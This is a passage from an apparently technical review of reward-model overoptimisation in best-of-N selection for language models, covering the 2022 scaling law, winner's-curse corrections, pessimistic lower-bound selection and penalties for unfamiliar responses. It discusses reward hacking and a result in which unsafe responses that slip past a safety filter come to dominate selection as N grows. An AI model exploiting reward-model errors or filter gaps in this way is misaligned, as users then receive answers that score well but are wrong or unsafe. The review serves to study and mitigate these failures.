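- Flawed responses: 1% of the responses have a true reward of −2 but an estimated reward of 5, and the reward model scores the rest perfectly.

| | Equal errors | Uneven errors | Flawed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
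| N = 10 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| N = 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 | −0.35 |
| N = 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.79 | −2.00 |
| Random pairs ordered correctly | 75% | 93% | 98% |

The reward model that orders the most pairs correctly does worst at large N, because best-of-N depends on the few responses with the highest scores, which have little effect on accuracy over random pairs.

With uneven errors and 100 candidates, about ten responses have large errors. The highest score among them is about 5, compared with about 2.5 among the accurately scored responses. The winner therefore usually comes from the group with large errors, where on average only a tenth of a high score reflects true reward. The winner's true reward recovers at very large N, but slowly, reaching about 1.0 at N = 10,000.

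In the third case, the true reward peaks at N = 13. Beyond that, the growing chance that a flawed response is among the candidates outweighs the benefit of having more good ones to choose from.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a general version of this result for systems that discard the responses a safety filter rejects, then return the highest-scoring one that remains. If unsafe responses that pass the filter vastly outnumber safe ones above a suitably high score, the probability of returning an unsafe response approaches 100% as N grows, however rare such responses are overall. For example, if 1% of all candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, this probability is at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. A small average error does not prevent this, because a rare group adds little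 to the average.

Even independent errors with the same distribution for every response can remove the gain if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the chance of an error above t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t³, while true rewards are normal. Among very many candidates, the highest score almost always belongs to the response with the largest error, which is on average no better than a randomly chosen response (own derivation).

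These causes need different remedies. Standard errors can help find responses with unusually noisy scores, but not a flawed response whose score is too high and has a small standard error.

### The KL divergence and the 2022 scaling law

Gao and colleagues related the gold score to how far selection moves the responses away from what the language model would normally produce. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

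KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π,

where π₀(y) is the probability that the language model generates y, and π(y) is the probability that best-of-N returns it. The logarithm is natural, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

For best-of-N, the divergence is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, u has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). Since log u averages −1/N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

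In general, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence (own derivation). It is exact only if no two responses tie, although Gao and colleagues treat it as exact. For example, if a language model always gave the same answer, selection would change nothing and the divergence would be zero for every N. The formula gives 3.9 for N = 128 and 10.0 for N = 60,000, so the divergence grows very slowly with N.

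With d = √KL, the gold score in their experiments followed

gold score = d(a − bd),

where the unselected responses score 0 on average, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). If the peak is at N = 128, the gain is still 94% of its maximum at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 60,000 (own calculation). The fall is thus gradual, and a developer who tests only a narrow range of N could easily miss it.

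Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Training on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Selection improved responses from a language model with 6 billion parameters less than responses from one with 1.2 billion, but gold scores for both models peaked at almost the same divergence.

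They attribute the bd² term mainly to responses unlike the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Ordinary noise would only reduce the coefficient a.

### More recent measurements

The 2022 law does not specify how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit for true rewards that are normal with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain cannot exceed

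σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model the data contain no information about any others. Beyond a certain N, more candidates therefore cannot help without more comparisons.

They measured the highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak closely followed a straight line in √log M. For the smallest reward model, the R² was 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a line in log M and 0.571 for a line in M. Under either of the first two fits, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the peak by no more than the previous one did. However, the gold scores were not exactly normal, and were skewed towards low values for all four prompts they examined.

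No gold reward model is needed when answers can be checked directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to select from up to 512 answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy also fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A peak chosen from several noisy measurements is slightly too high because of the optimizer's curse, but this could not explain the large fall on BigBench-Hard.

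The evidence from robotics is more mixed. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose N short sequences of actions and used a simulator with deliberate errors to choose one. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75. With a perfect simulator, it reached 49.8%.

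In one group of tasks, safe success fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. But Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed the effect, and each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the difference is only 1.4 standard errors (own calculation). Their evidence about individual choices is stronger. For one kind of error, they reused the same saved situations and always chose from actions the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of chosen actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

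### Confidence intervals for the winner

After selection, the winner's ordinary 95% confidence interval also contains its true reward less than 95% of the time. If 128 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the interval contains the true reward only when the largest of the 128 errors is below 1.96 standard errors, which happens 4% of the time. In the Gaussian example, where the candidates differ in quality, coverage is about 57% (own calculation).

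Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found the same problem in simulations based on a job-training experiment at 13 US sites. The highest of the 13 estimates was above the true effect about 85% of the time, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to make the intervals wide enough to cover all candidates at once. With 128 candidates, if each interval extends 3.55 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, all the intervals, including the winner's, contain their true values in at least 95% of repeated samples. This assumes that the estimates are normal and that the candidates do not depend on the comparisons used to fit the reward model. If developers have trained the language model to score highly on the same reward model, the intervals must cover every response the language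 model might have learned to produce. For a linear reward with 2,048 features, they must then extend about 46 standard errors either side (own calculation).

The interval can be narrower if the winner is well ahead. Andrews and colleagues derive intervals that are valid among the repeated samples in which the same option wins. If errors are independent, the winner's estimate in those samples follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. For example, if the standard error is 1 and the runner-up scores 1.9, a winning score of 4.0 is corrected to 3.98, but a winning score of 2.0 is corrected to −4.8 (own calculation), because such a narrow lead is compatible with a wide range of true rewards, including very low ones.

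The top scores among 128 responses to the same prompt are normally close, so the conditional method would often give extremely wide intervals. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid that combines it with intervals for all options at once. The hybrid guarantees coverage on average across the possible winners, instead of separately for each one. When they used it to estimate how much children would benefit from growing up in the neighbourhoods estimated to be best in 50 US areas, its intervals were 3.6 percentile points wide on average, compared with 21.5 for the conditional method and 1.1 for ordinary intervals.

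Another option is to choose the winner with one half of the data and compute its interval from the other half. The interval is then valid, but the choice is worse. In the job-training simulations, splitting the data reduced the average effect of the chosen site by over 25%. In the Gaussian example with 128 candidates, if all the error comes from limited data, splitting would reduce the winner's true reward from 1.8 to 1.5 (own calculation). For reward models, the two halves should contain different raters, though any error that both halves share would remain.

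These methods correct what a developer reports about the winner, but Smith and Winkler's 2006 remedy can also change which response wins. It combines each estimate with a prior distribution of true values and ranks the options by expected value. In the Gaussian example, this halves every score, which removes the overestimate but leaves the order unchanged. With uneven errors, it reduces a noisy score of 6 to 0.6, so an accurately scored response with 1.5 would win (own calculation).

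The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the prior. Andrews and colleagues tested a normal prior estimated from the neighbourhood data, whose true distribution was not quite normal. In their simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time across the 50 areas.

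## Choosing the response with the highest lower bound

Pessimistic best-of-N replaces each candidate's estimated reward with a cautious one,

lower bound = estimated reward − λ × standard error,

and returns the candidate with the highest lower bound. The developer chooses the penalty strength λ. With λ = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-N, and with λ = 1.96 it compares the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

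Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and response B has an estimated reward of 2.4 with a standard error of 0.8. Ordinary best-of-N selects B because its estimate is 0.4 higher. Subtracting λ standard errors from each estimate lowers B by 0.6λ more than A, so A is selected once λ exceeds 0.67. At λ = 1.96, the lower bounds are 1.61 for A and 0.83 for B.

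If both responses had a standard error of 0.8, the penalty would be the same for both, and B would have the higher lower bound at every λ. Pessimism can therefore change the choice only when the candidates for a prompt have different standard errors. The two intervals that Liu and colleagues report for pairs of responses have almost the same width, which suggests a standard error of about 0.42 for every response. If two candidates' standard errors differed by 5% around that value, a λ of 1.96 could reverse a lead of at most 0.04 (own calculation).

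### Why only a good candidate needs good data

Pessimistic best-of-N has a guarantee with a very short proof. Let r(a) be the true reward of candidate a, m(a) its margin (λ times its standard error) and L(a) its lower bound. Let a* be the candidate with the highest true reward and â the one that the rule returns. Suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the true reward. Then

1. r(a*) − r(â) ≤ r(a*) − L(â), because the true reward of â is at least its lower bound.
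2. r(a*) − L(â) ≤ r(a*) − L(a*), because no candidate has a higher lower bound than â.
3. r(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2m(a*), because the estimate for a* is at most m(a*) too low, and the lower bound subtracts another m(a*).

The loss from choosing â instead of the best candidate is therefore at most twice the best candidate's margin. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this argument in a footnote of *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and regard it as folklore.

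For ordinary best-of-N, the same reasoning gives a limit of m(a*) + m(â). The second term is the winner's margin, and a candidate with a large standard error is more likely to win by luck. With pessimism, the limit doesn't depend on the margins of the bad candidates, so the guarantee is just as strong even if raters supplied almost no evidence about them.

The data don't have to cover the best candidate. Xiao and colleagues credit Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare with a version in which any candidate a can replace a*, provided r(a*) − r(a) is added to the limit. Suppose the best response has a margin of 2, and another response is 0.3 worse but has a margin of 0.2. The loss is then at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, instead of 2 × 2 = 4 (own calculation).

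### From offline reinforcement learning to reward models

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from existing records and cannot try anything new. A system that can still experiment often adds a bonus to uncertain options, because trying them provides information. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) turn that bonus into a penalty, because an offline system gets no further experience to correct a wrong guess.

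Records may cover some options much better than others, and an option tried only once may have a high average by luck. Suppose one option has a true value of 1 and 100 trials, and 20 others have a true value of 0 and one trial each. Each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest average selects one of the options with a true value of 0 about 96% of the time. Picking the highest lower bound with λ = 1.96 does so about 6% of the time (own calculation).

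Jin and colleagues prove that the loss from their pessimistic method is at most twice the total penalty along the best course of action. Their proof extends the three-step argument to a sequence of decisions. They also show that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case with the same data.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied pessimism to reward models fitted to human comparisons. They assume that the reward is linear and that all raters follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Their method builds a confidence region around the fitted weights and scores each policy (a rule for picking responses) by the lowest average reward that any weights in the region would give it. When the number of features d is large, the region's width is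 proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons.

They also prove that, in a problem with four possible responses, picking the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the loss of the pessimistic rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A loss like this can persist however large the dataset grows if one response appears in only about one comparison. If that response wins its comparison, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows (own illustration).

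Liu and colleagues adapt this approach to best-of-N and to raters who differ in rationality. In the notation used here, their theorem states that the average loss over prompts is at most

3λ √(φ̄ᵀΣφ̄),

where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the best candidates and Σ is the covariance matrix of the fitted reward weights. Because Σ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The factor is 3 instead of 2, probably to leave room for error in the estimate of Σ (own inference).

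The printed formula averages the features before computing a standard error, which cannot be right in general. If the best candidates' features cancel out across prompts, φ̄ is zero and the formula gives a loss limit of zero, although the rule can still choose badly on individual prompts. Applying the three steps to each prompt gives the average of the standard errors, which is never smaller than the standard error of the average (own derivation). Averaging first suits the method of Zhu and colleagues because they compute one lower bound for a whole policy, whereas pessimistic best-of-N computes one for each response. The correction makes the limit larger but leaves the 1/√n rate unchanged.

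### Removing the uncertainty that candidates share

A lower bound for a linear reward is the lowest reward that any weights in a confidence region would give the response. The weights that produce this minimum can differ between candidates, but all candidates share one set of true weights. Comparing two candidates by their lower bounds can therefore count an error that would affect both equally.

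Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting a reference vector v from every feature vector before computing the bound. This lowers every reward by θ·v, so the true ranking stays the same, but the standard errors change. In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and raters compare only these two. The comparisons contain no information about the first feature's weight, so the standard error of either response can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting v = (1, 0) makes the first feature zero for both responses, so uncertainty about its weight no longer affects the standard errors. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

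Liu and colleagues use no reference vector, which is equivalent to setting v = 0. This can perversely make the rule select the response with the lower estimated reward even when the comparisons are equally informative about how each response differs from a typical one. Suppose two features have estimated weights of 0.1 and 0.5, with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.1 and uncorrelated errors. A typical response has features (1, 0.2), response C has (1.1, 0.2) and response D has (0.9, 0.2), so C and D are equally far from the typical response. C's estimated reward is higher by 0.02. With v = 0, the standard errors are 0.55 for C and 0.45 for D, so at λ = 1.96 the rule selects D. With v = (1, 0.2), both standard errors are 0.05, and the rule selects C (own calculation).

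When the shared part of the features dominates, the penalty no longer singles out unfamiliar responses. Write a candidate's features as c + u, where all candidates share c, and let s be the standard error of θ̂·c. If s is large, the candidate's standard error is approximately s + cᵀΣu/s. Apart from a constant, the lower bound is then

(θ̂ − λΣc/s)·u,

which is an ordinary linear reward with slightly different weights. Pessimistic best-of-N would return almost the same responses as ordinary best-of-N with those weights (own derivation).

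Setting the reference vector v to a response's feature vector makes that response the default. If v is the feature vector of A, then A has no penalty, and B wins only if its estimated lead over A exceeds λ times the standard error of the difference. If v is the feature vector of B, A needs that lead to win. For best-of-N, a neutral choice would be the average feature vector of all candidates for the prompt. The bound would then measure how confidently each candidate improves on a typical answer, and the arbitrary zero point of the reward would cancel (own suggestion).

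### How large the penalty has to be

The guarantee holds only if the margins are wide enough, and the required width depends on how many responses they must cover. With 128 candidates, the three steps rely on 129 conditions. Each of the 128 estimates must not exceed the candidate's true reward by more than its margin, and the best candidate's estimate must also not fall below its true reward by more than its margin. Splitting a 5% risk of error equally among these conditions gives λ ≈ 3.4. Doing the same for 128 candidates on each of 805 prompts gives λ ≈ 4.9 (own calculation). Covering every response that 2,048 features could describe takes λ ≈ 46, as with confidence intervals for the winner.

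The theorem of Liu and colleagues relies on a region that contains all the true weights at once, so it needs the last of these values. They state only that the region is wide enough for some significance level α. Since λ grows without limit as α approaches zero, this gives no practical guidance. With the number of features in their PRISM fit, α would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. If the standard error is 0.42, the theorem would limit the loss to about 58 units of reward, while the good and bad cocktail recipes in their example differ by 1.55 (own calculation).

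The paper's comparison of two language models uses α = 0.05, which corresponds to λ = 1.96. The main text doesn't give a value for the best-of-N experiment, but it is probably the same. If the errors were independent, the lower bounds at λ = 1.96 would almost never hold for all 128 candidates at once. But the estimated rewards all depend on the same fitted weights, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, all 128 true rewards would be above their lower bounds about 88% of the time (own calculation). A λ of 1.96 may therefore come closer to the guarantee than the simple corrections suggest.

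Raising λ to be safe has a drawback, because at very large values the rule ignores the estimated reward and returns the candidate with the smallest standard error. Yu and colleagues varied the weight of a different penalty, which measures how atypical a response is, on school mathematics problems with 512 candidates. Accuracy was 71.2% with the reward alone, 76.0% with a penalty weight of 0.4, 81.0% with 0.8, and 79.8% with the penalty alone. The best weight was between the extremes, and the theory would not have predicted its value.

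A developer can instead choose λ by selecting responses with several values of λ, asking new raters to compare them, and keeping the value whose responses win most often. Raters only need to judge prompts for which different values select different responses, which reduces the cost (own suggestion).

### The test with Eurus-RM-7B

To test pessimistic best-of-N, Liu and colleagues used mistral-7b-sft-beta to generate 128 responses to each of the 805 AlpacaFarm prompts. Each rule selected one of N responses using the reward model fitted to PRISM, and Eurus-RM-7B, the gold reward model, scored the selected responses.

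The pessimism penalty was applied to ordinary best-of-N and to three existing variants. The Wasserstein variant lowers the scores of candidates that differ from the others, the KL variant those of candidates that depart from the language model's usual output, and the length variant those of short responses. The table gives the average gold score of the selected responses without and with the pessimism penalty.

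| N | Ordinary | Wasserstein | KL | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 → 254.7 | 387.2 → 386.0 | 232.7 → 237.5 | 295.2 → 295.6 |
| 40 | 294.7 → 299.8 | 358.8 → 364.2 | 246.5 → 246.8 | 322.0 → 325.3 |
| 60 | 276.2 → 281.9 | 359.9 → 371.9 | 234.6 → 234.1 | 317.2 → 319.2 |
| 80 | 258.9 → 261.6 | 352.9 → 355.4 | 220.5 → 221.3 | 314.4 → 318.7 |
| 128 | 244.3 → 249.7 | 342.5 → 345.9 | 214.0 → 212.8 | 298.0 → 298.8 |

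Pessimism gives the higher score in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The gains range from 0.1% to 3.3%, and only one exceeds 2.5%. These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero point of the Eurus scale, so the differences in points between rules are a better measure of the gains. Pessimism adds 1.7 to 5.7 points to ordinary best-of-N. Switching to the Wasserstein rule without pessimism adds 64 to 134 points, 13 to 79 times as much at the same N (own calculation).

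The results have no standard errors. If the 20 comparisons were independent and pessimism made no difference, 17 or more wins would occur about once in 780 experiments (own calculation). But all 20 use the same prompts, fitted weights and judge, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. A different sample of PRISM raters would have changed the weights in all 20 comparisons. Measuring the uncertainty would require resampling the raters, refitting the reward model and repeating the selection each time. Resampling the prompts would account only for the choice of prompts.

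Pessimism also does not visibly reduce over-optimisation. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the gold score falls from 294.7 to 244.3 without pessimism and from 299.8 to 249.7 with it, or about 17% in both cases. At N = 128, both rules do worse than at N = 20. The published scores start at N = 20, so they do not show whether either rule beats a single random response.

A likely reason is that the standard errors cover sampling error in the weights but not other sources of error. PRISM's raters may have liked different answers from those Eurus scores highly, and a weight that fits 50-word answers may be wrong for longer ones. The length rule supports this explanation. Preferring longer responses raises the gold score by 54 points at N = 128, so the PRISM reward model probably selects answers that are too short to score well on Eurus (own inference).

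Nearly equal standard errors would also limit the effect. Liu and colleagues do not subtract a reference vector, so the penalty also changes the weights slightly, and some of the gain may come from this change rather than from avoiding uncertain responses. A simple control (own suggestion) would be to shuffle the standard errors among the candidates for each prompt and apply the same λ. If the shuffled values did as well, the gain would be unrelated to uncertainty.

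### When a lower bound is the wrong rule

Even with accurate standard errors, choosing the response with the highest lower bound is not always best. Xiao and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which each option has its own set of noisy trials, and compared picking the option with the highest average, the highest lower bound or the highest upper bound. With suitably chosen margins, all three rules have a worst-case loss within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. If every option has the same number of trials, the three rules make the same choice.

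Choosing the option with the highest lower bound works well when the data cover at least one good option thoroughly. Choosing the one with the highest upper bound works well when the data cover all the bad options thoroughly but contain little about the good ones, because an option with little data is then probably good. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can be close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times that of another reasonable rule.

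In the original example, with λ = 1.96, A's true reward lies between 1.61 and 2.39, and B's between 0.83 and 3.97. Choosing A guarantees a reward of at least 1.61, compared with 0.83 for B. But B could be better than A by as much as 2.36, while A could be better than B by at most 1.56. Pessimism therefore protects the user against a bad answer but sometimes misses a much better one. When each of two candidates' true rewards can lie anywhere in its interval, regardless of the other, choosing the one with the higher estimate always gives the smaller worst-case loss (own derivation).

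The case for choosing by the lower bound gets stronger as the number of candidates grows. With many candidates, the best response is likely to be some third candidate, E, rather than A or B. The worst-case loss is then E's upper bound minus the lower bound of the chosen response, so A, which has the higher lower bound, is the safer choice (own derivation). Xiao and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations. With two options, the lower and upper bounds were each best on half of the problems. With more options, the lower bound was best on a growing share. They also compared theoretical limits on the loss when a random subset of the options has unlimited data and the others have one trial each. With 128 options, the lower bound has the smaller limit in at least 99% of cases (own calculation from their formula).

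That result assumes that coverage is unrelated to quality, which is doubtful for reward models. Raters usually judge responses from existing models. When a developer later applies the reward model to a stronger language model, the stronger model's best responses may be the ones least like anything the raters saw, and a lower bound would penalise them for being new. But if raters mostly compared good responses, an unfamiliar response is more likely to be bad, and the penalty is justified.

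Xiao and colleagues identify one property that pessimism has and that plain maximisation and the upper bound lack. Its loss is never much larger than the error one would make in estimating the value of the best option if one knew which option was best. This explains how Jin and colleagues could call pessimism optimal, because their standard also allows a larger loss when the data cover the best course of action poorly.

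### Shrinking the estimates instead

A developer who wants the highest reward on average, and does not mind risk, can instead use Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which ranks candidates by their expected true reward under a prior distribution. Suppose the true rewards of the candidates are normal with mean m₀ and variance s², and an estimate has a standard error e. The expected true reward given the estimate is then

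m₀ + (estimate − m₀) × s²/(s² + e²).

This pulls each estimate towards m₀, with a stronger pull on more uncertain estimates. With m₀ = 0 and s = 1, A's 2.0 becomes 1.92 and B's 2.4 becomes 1.46, so A has the higher estimate. With m₀ = 2, A stays at 2.0 and B becomes 2.24, so B has the higher estimate (own calculation). The lower bound gives the same choice in both cases because it doesn't depend on the usual reward for the prompt.

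Lower bounds help most when some scores are much noisier than others, and shrinkage works about equally well in that case. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the scores were very noisy, ordinary best-of-N with 100 candidates selected responses with an average true reward of 0.77. If the developer knows which scores are noisy, pessimism with λ = 1.96 raises this to about 2.4, and shrinkage to about 2.5 (own calculation). These gains are far larger than those in the PRISM experiment because the standard errors here are correct and differ greatly between candidates.

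When uncertainty is milder, choosing the highest lower bound can mean rejecting a response that is probably better. Suppose one response has a known reward of 1.0, and another has an estimated reward of 1.8 with a standard error of 0.5. At λ = 1.96, the second response's lower bound is 0.82, so pessimistic selection would return the first. But with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the second response has an expected reward of 1.44 and an 84% chance of being better (own calculation). Rejecting it makes sense only if the harm from a poor answer outweighs the benefit of a good one, as it might for medical or legal advice.

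Shrinkage depends on the prior, and treating each candidate separately ignores the errors they share. For a linear reward, the prior can be put on the weights θ instead. Maximising the posterior is then the same as fitting the weights with a penalty on their squared size. If the posterior is approximately normal, ordinary best-of-N with those weights returns the candidate with the highest expected reward, and needs no standard error during selection (own derivation). Fitting the weights this way already adjusts for uncertainty, including the correlations between candidates.

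### Penalising the variance

Some rules subtract a multiple of the variance instead of the standard error. Hahami and colleagues try to justify this using the objective that developers use to train language models with a reward model. That objective is the average reward minus c times the KL divergence from the original model, where c sets how strongly training discourages drift. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/c), where r is the response's reward.

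If the reward r is uncertain, one can average exp(r/c) over its possible values. For a normally distributed reward, this has the same effect as training on

mean + variance/(2c).

Uncertainty therefore increases the effective reward, because the exponential function rises so steeply that a chance of a very high reward counts for more than an equal chance of a very low one. For example, if r is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and c = 1, the effective reward is 1.43, although the mean is 1 (own calculation).

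The penalty appears only after Hahami and colleagues add an imaginary adversary. The adversary can shift probability towards low rewards, and minimises the expected reward plus b times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original one. The minimum is their formula for combining an ensemble's scores. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b.

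In the same example with b = 1, the adversary raises the probability of a zero reward from 50% to 88%, and the effective reward falls to 0.57 (own calculation). The KL-regularised objective therefore does not imply pessimism by itself. A developer has to choose to guard against the worst case and decide how powerful the adversary should be. Hahami and colleagues set b equal to c for simplicity, which removes one number to tune, but they note that the two play different roles and need not be equal. They illustrate the formula with an invented ensemble and do not test it on a real reward model.

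With variances of 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B, A scores higher under the variance rule when b is below 0.75. Unlike the multiplier of a standard error, b depends on the units of reward, so if all rewards double, b must also double to keep the same choices.

The two penalties also respond differently to more data. With b = 0.5, both the variance rule and the lower bound with λ = 1.96 choose A. If four times as many comparisons halve both standard errors and leave the estimates unchanged, the lower bounds become 1.80 for A and 1.62 for B, so the lower-bound rule still chooses A. The variance rule's scores become 1.99 for A and 2.24 for B, so it switches to B (own calculation). The variance penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard-error penalty in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data the variance penalty becomes smaller than the likely error in the estimate. The three-step guarantee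 then no longer applies to the variance rule, but the rule also stops rejecting responses whose estimated lead is large compared with the remaining uncertainty.

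## Rules that penalise unfamiliar responses or soften the maximum

Pessimistic best-of-N needs a standard error for every candidate, and standard errors computed from rater comparisons can miss a response that scores highly for a bad reason. Several other rules are meant to avoid such responses without using standard errors. Some penalise unusual responses, some limit how far selection can move from the language model's ordinary output, and some do not always choose the highest-scoring candidate.

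### Caution: a penalty on unfamiliar responses

Reinforcement learning systems sometimes receive a "curiosity" bonus for exploring situations that a small network predicts badly, because a bad prediction suggests that the situation is new. Yu and colleagues turn this bonus into a penalty, which they call caution.

A reward model passes the text of a prompt and response through a stack of layers. Yu and colleagues take the numbers that come out of the tenth layer as a target and train a second, simpler network to reproduce them. The training examples are up to 5,000 answers that the language model itself wrote to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and they need no human judgements. The second network predicts the target well for ordinary answers and badly for unusual ones. The rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

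estimated reward − λ × ‖prediction − target‖².

The penalty therefore measures how unusual a response is for this language model, not how little the raters' comparisons reveal about it.

The table shows how often each rule chose a correct answer from 512 generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The second network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two tests measure how well the penalty works on unfamiliar problems.

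| Test | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

One GSM8K problem asks how much someone owes after three months on a debt of $100 at 2% interest a month. The correct answer is $106. One response treated the monthly rate as annual, also made an arithmetic mistake, and arrived at $105. The reward and the prediction error were both high for this response and both low for one that gave the correct answer.

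The correct response also ended with its answer in the format the prompt required, and the wrong one did not. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty helps on easy problems by filtering out badly formatted answers. A few lines of code could do the same, so a stricter test would discard those answers first and then compare the rules (own suggestion).

Final accuracy was 81% to 82% when the second network was simpler than the target, and 78% to 80% when it had the same architecture. The network with the same architecture predicted the target more accurately, but a network that predicts too well does so even for unusual responses, which are then not penalised. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network reduced the best final accuracy to 74.9%.

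Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting, but their assumptions are strong. They assume that responses are drawn from a normal distribution and that the true reward depends linearly on a few of the responses' features. The reward model weights those features perfectly, so all its errors come from other features, which never vary in the examples that train the second network. The prediction error then measures how much a candidate differs from those examples in exactly the features that cause mistakes. The proof also requires the two sets of features to be uncorrelated among the candidates, an assumption missing from the theorem (own derivation). This assumption would fail if, for example, the reward model overrated length and longer answers also tended to be better.

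Even ordinary best-of-N improves with N in this setting, as it does with the linear reward models discussed earlier, so the theorem does not explain the drops in accuracy that caution is meant to prevent. The theorem also assumes a random target network, the version that did much worse in the experiments.

### When ignoring the reward works best

On BigBench-Hard, selection by reward alone did far worse at N = 512 than with fewer candidates. Among the top-scoring candidates, a higher score was therefore a sign of a wrong answer, and giving the reward any weight made selection worse. Selecting by the penalty alone returns the most typical answer, much like a vote among the candidates. This works if the language model's usual answer is correct, but it cannot correct a mistake the model usually makes.

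Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, found the same pattern with responses to general instructions. They generated 128 responses to each prompt with mistral-7b-sft-beta, selected one with each of five reward models, and used Eurus-RM-7B as the gold reward model. One of their rules ignores the reward and returns the response most similar to the other candidates.

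On prompts about harmlessness, the similarity rule won 57.4% of comparisons against best-of-N with the reward model SHP-Large, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the gold scores. Even a random candidate won 52.7%. Against best-of-N with RM-Mistral-7B, whose correlation was 0.60, the similarity rule won 14.8% and a random candidate won 7.1%.

If a rule that ignores the reward succeeds, that is therefore mainly evidence that the reward model is poor. A developer can easily check for this by comparing best-of-N at the intended N with a randomly chosen response (own suggestion). If best-of-N is no better, improving the reward model is more urgent than tuning a penalty.

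### Wasserstein, length and KL penalties

Jinnai and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein and KL rules in 2024, and Ichihara and colleagues added the length rule. Each subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward, multiplied by a weight w that the developer chooses:

- The Wasserstein penalty is the response's average distance from all N candidates. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
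- The length penalty is 1 divided by the number of tokens (words or parts of words). With w = 20, it takes 0.2 from a response of 100 tokens and 0.1 from one of 200.
- The KL penalty is −log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the probability that the language model generates response y. This is the KL divergence between always returning y and the model's usual behaviour.

The Wasserstein penalty resembles caution but compares a response with the other candidates for the same prompt. Yu and colleagues object that the computation it requires grows with N². With cosine distance, however, a response's average distance from the candidates equals 1 minus the dot product of its normalised vector and the mean of all the normalised vectors, so the computation needs to grow only with N (own derivation).

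Ichihara and colleagues chose each weight on 1,000 separate prompts, then compared each rule with ordinary best-of-N in 15 tests, using five reward models on three datasets. The length rule won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons, and the Wasserstein rule between 49.0% and 62.2%. Each test had only 805 or 1,000 prompts, so most results were close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance. The Wasserstein rule's two largest gains came on harmlessness, with the two reward models that correlated least with the gold scores.

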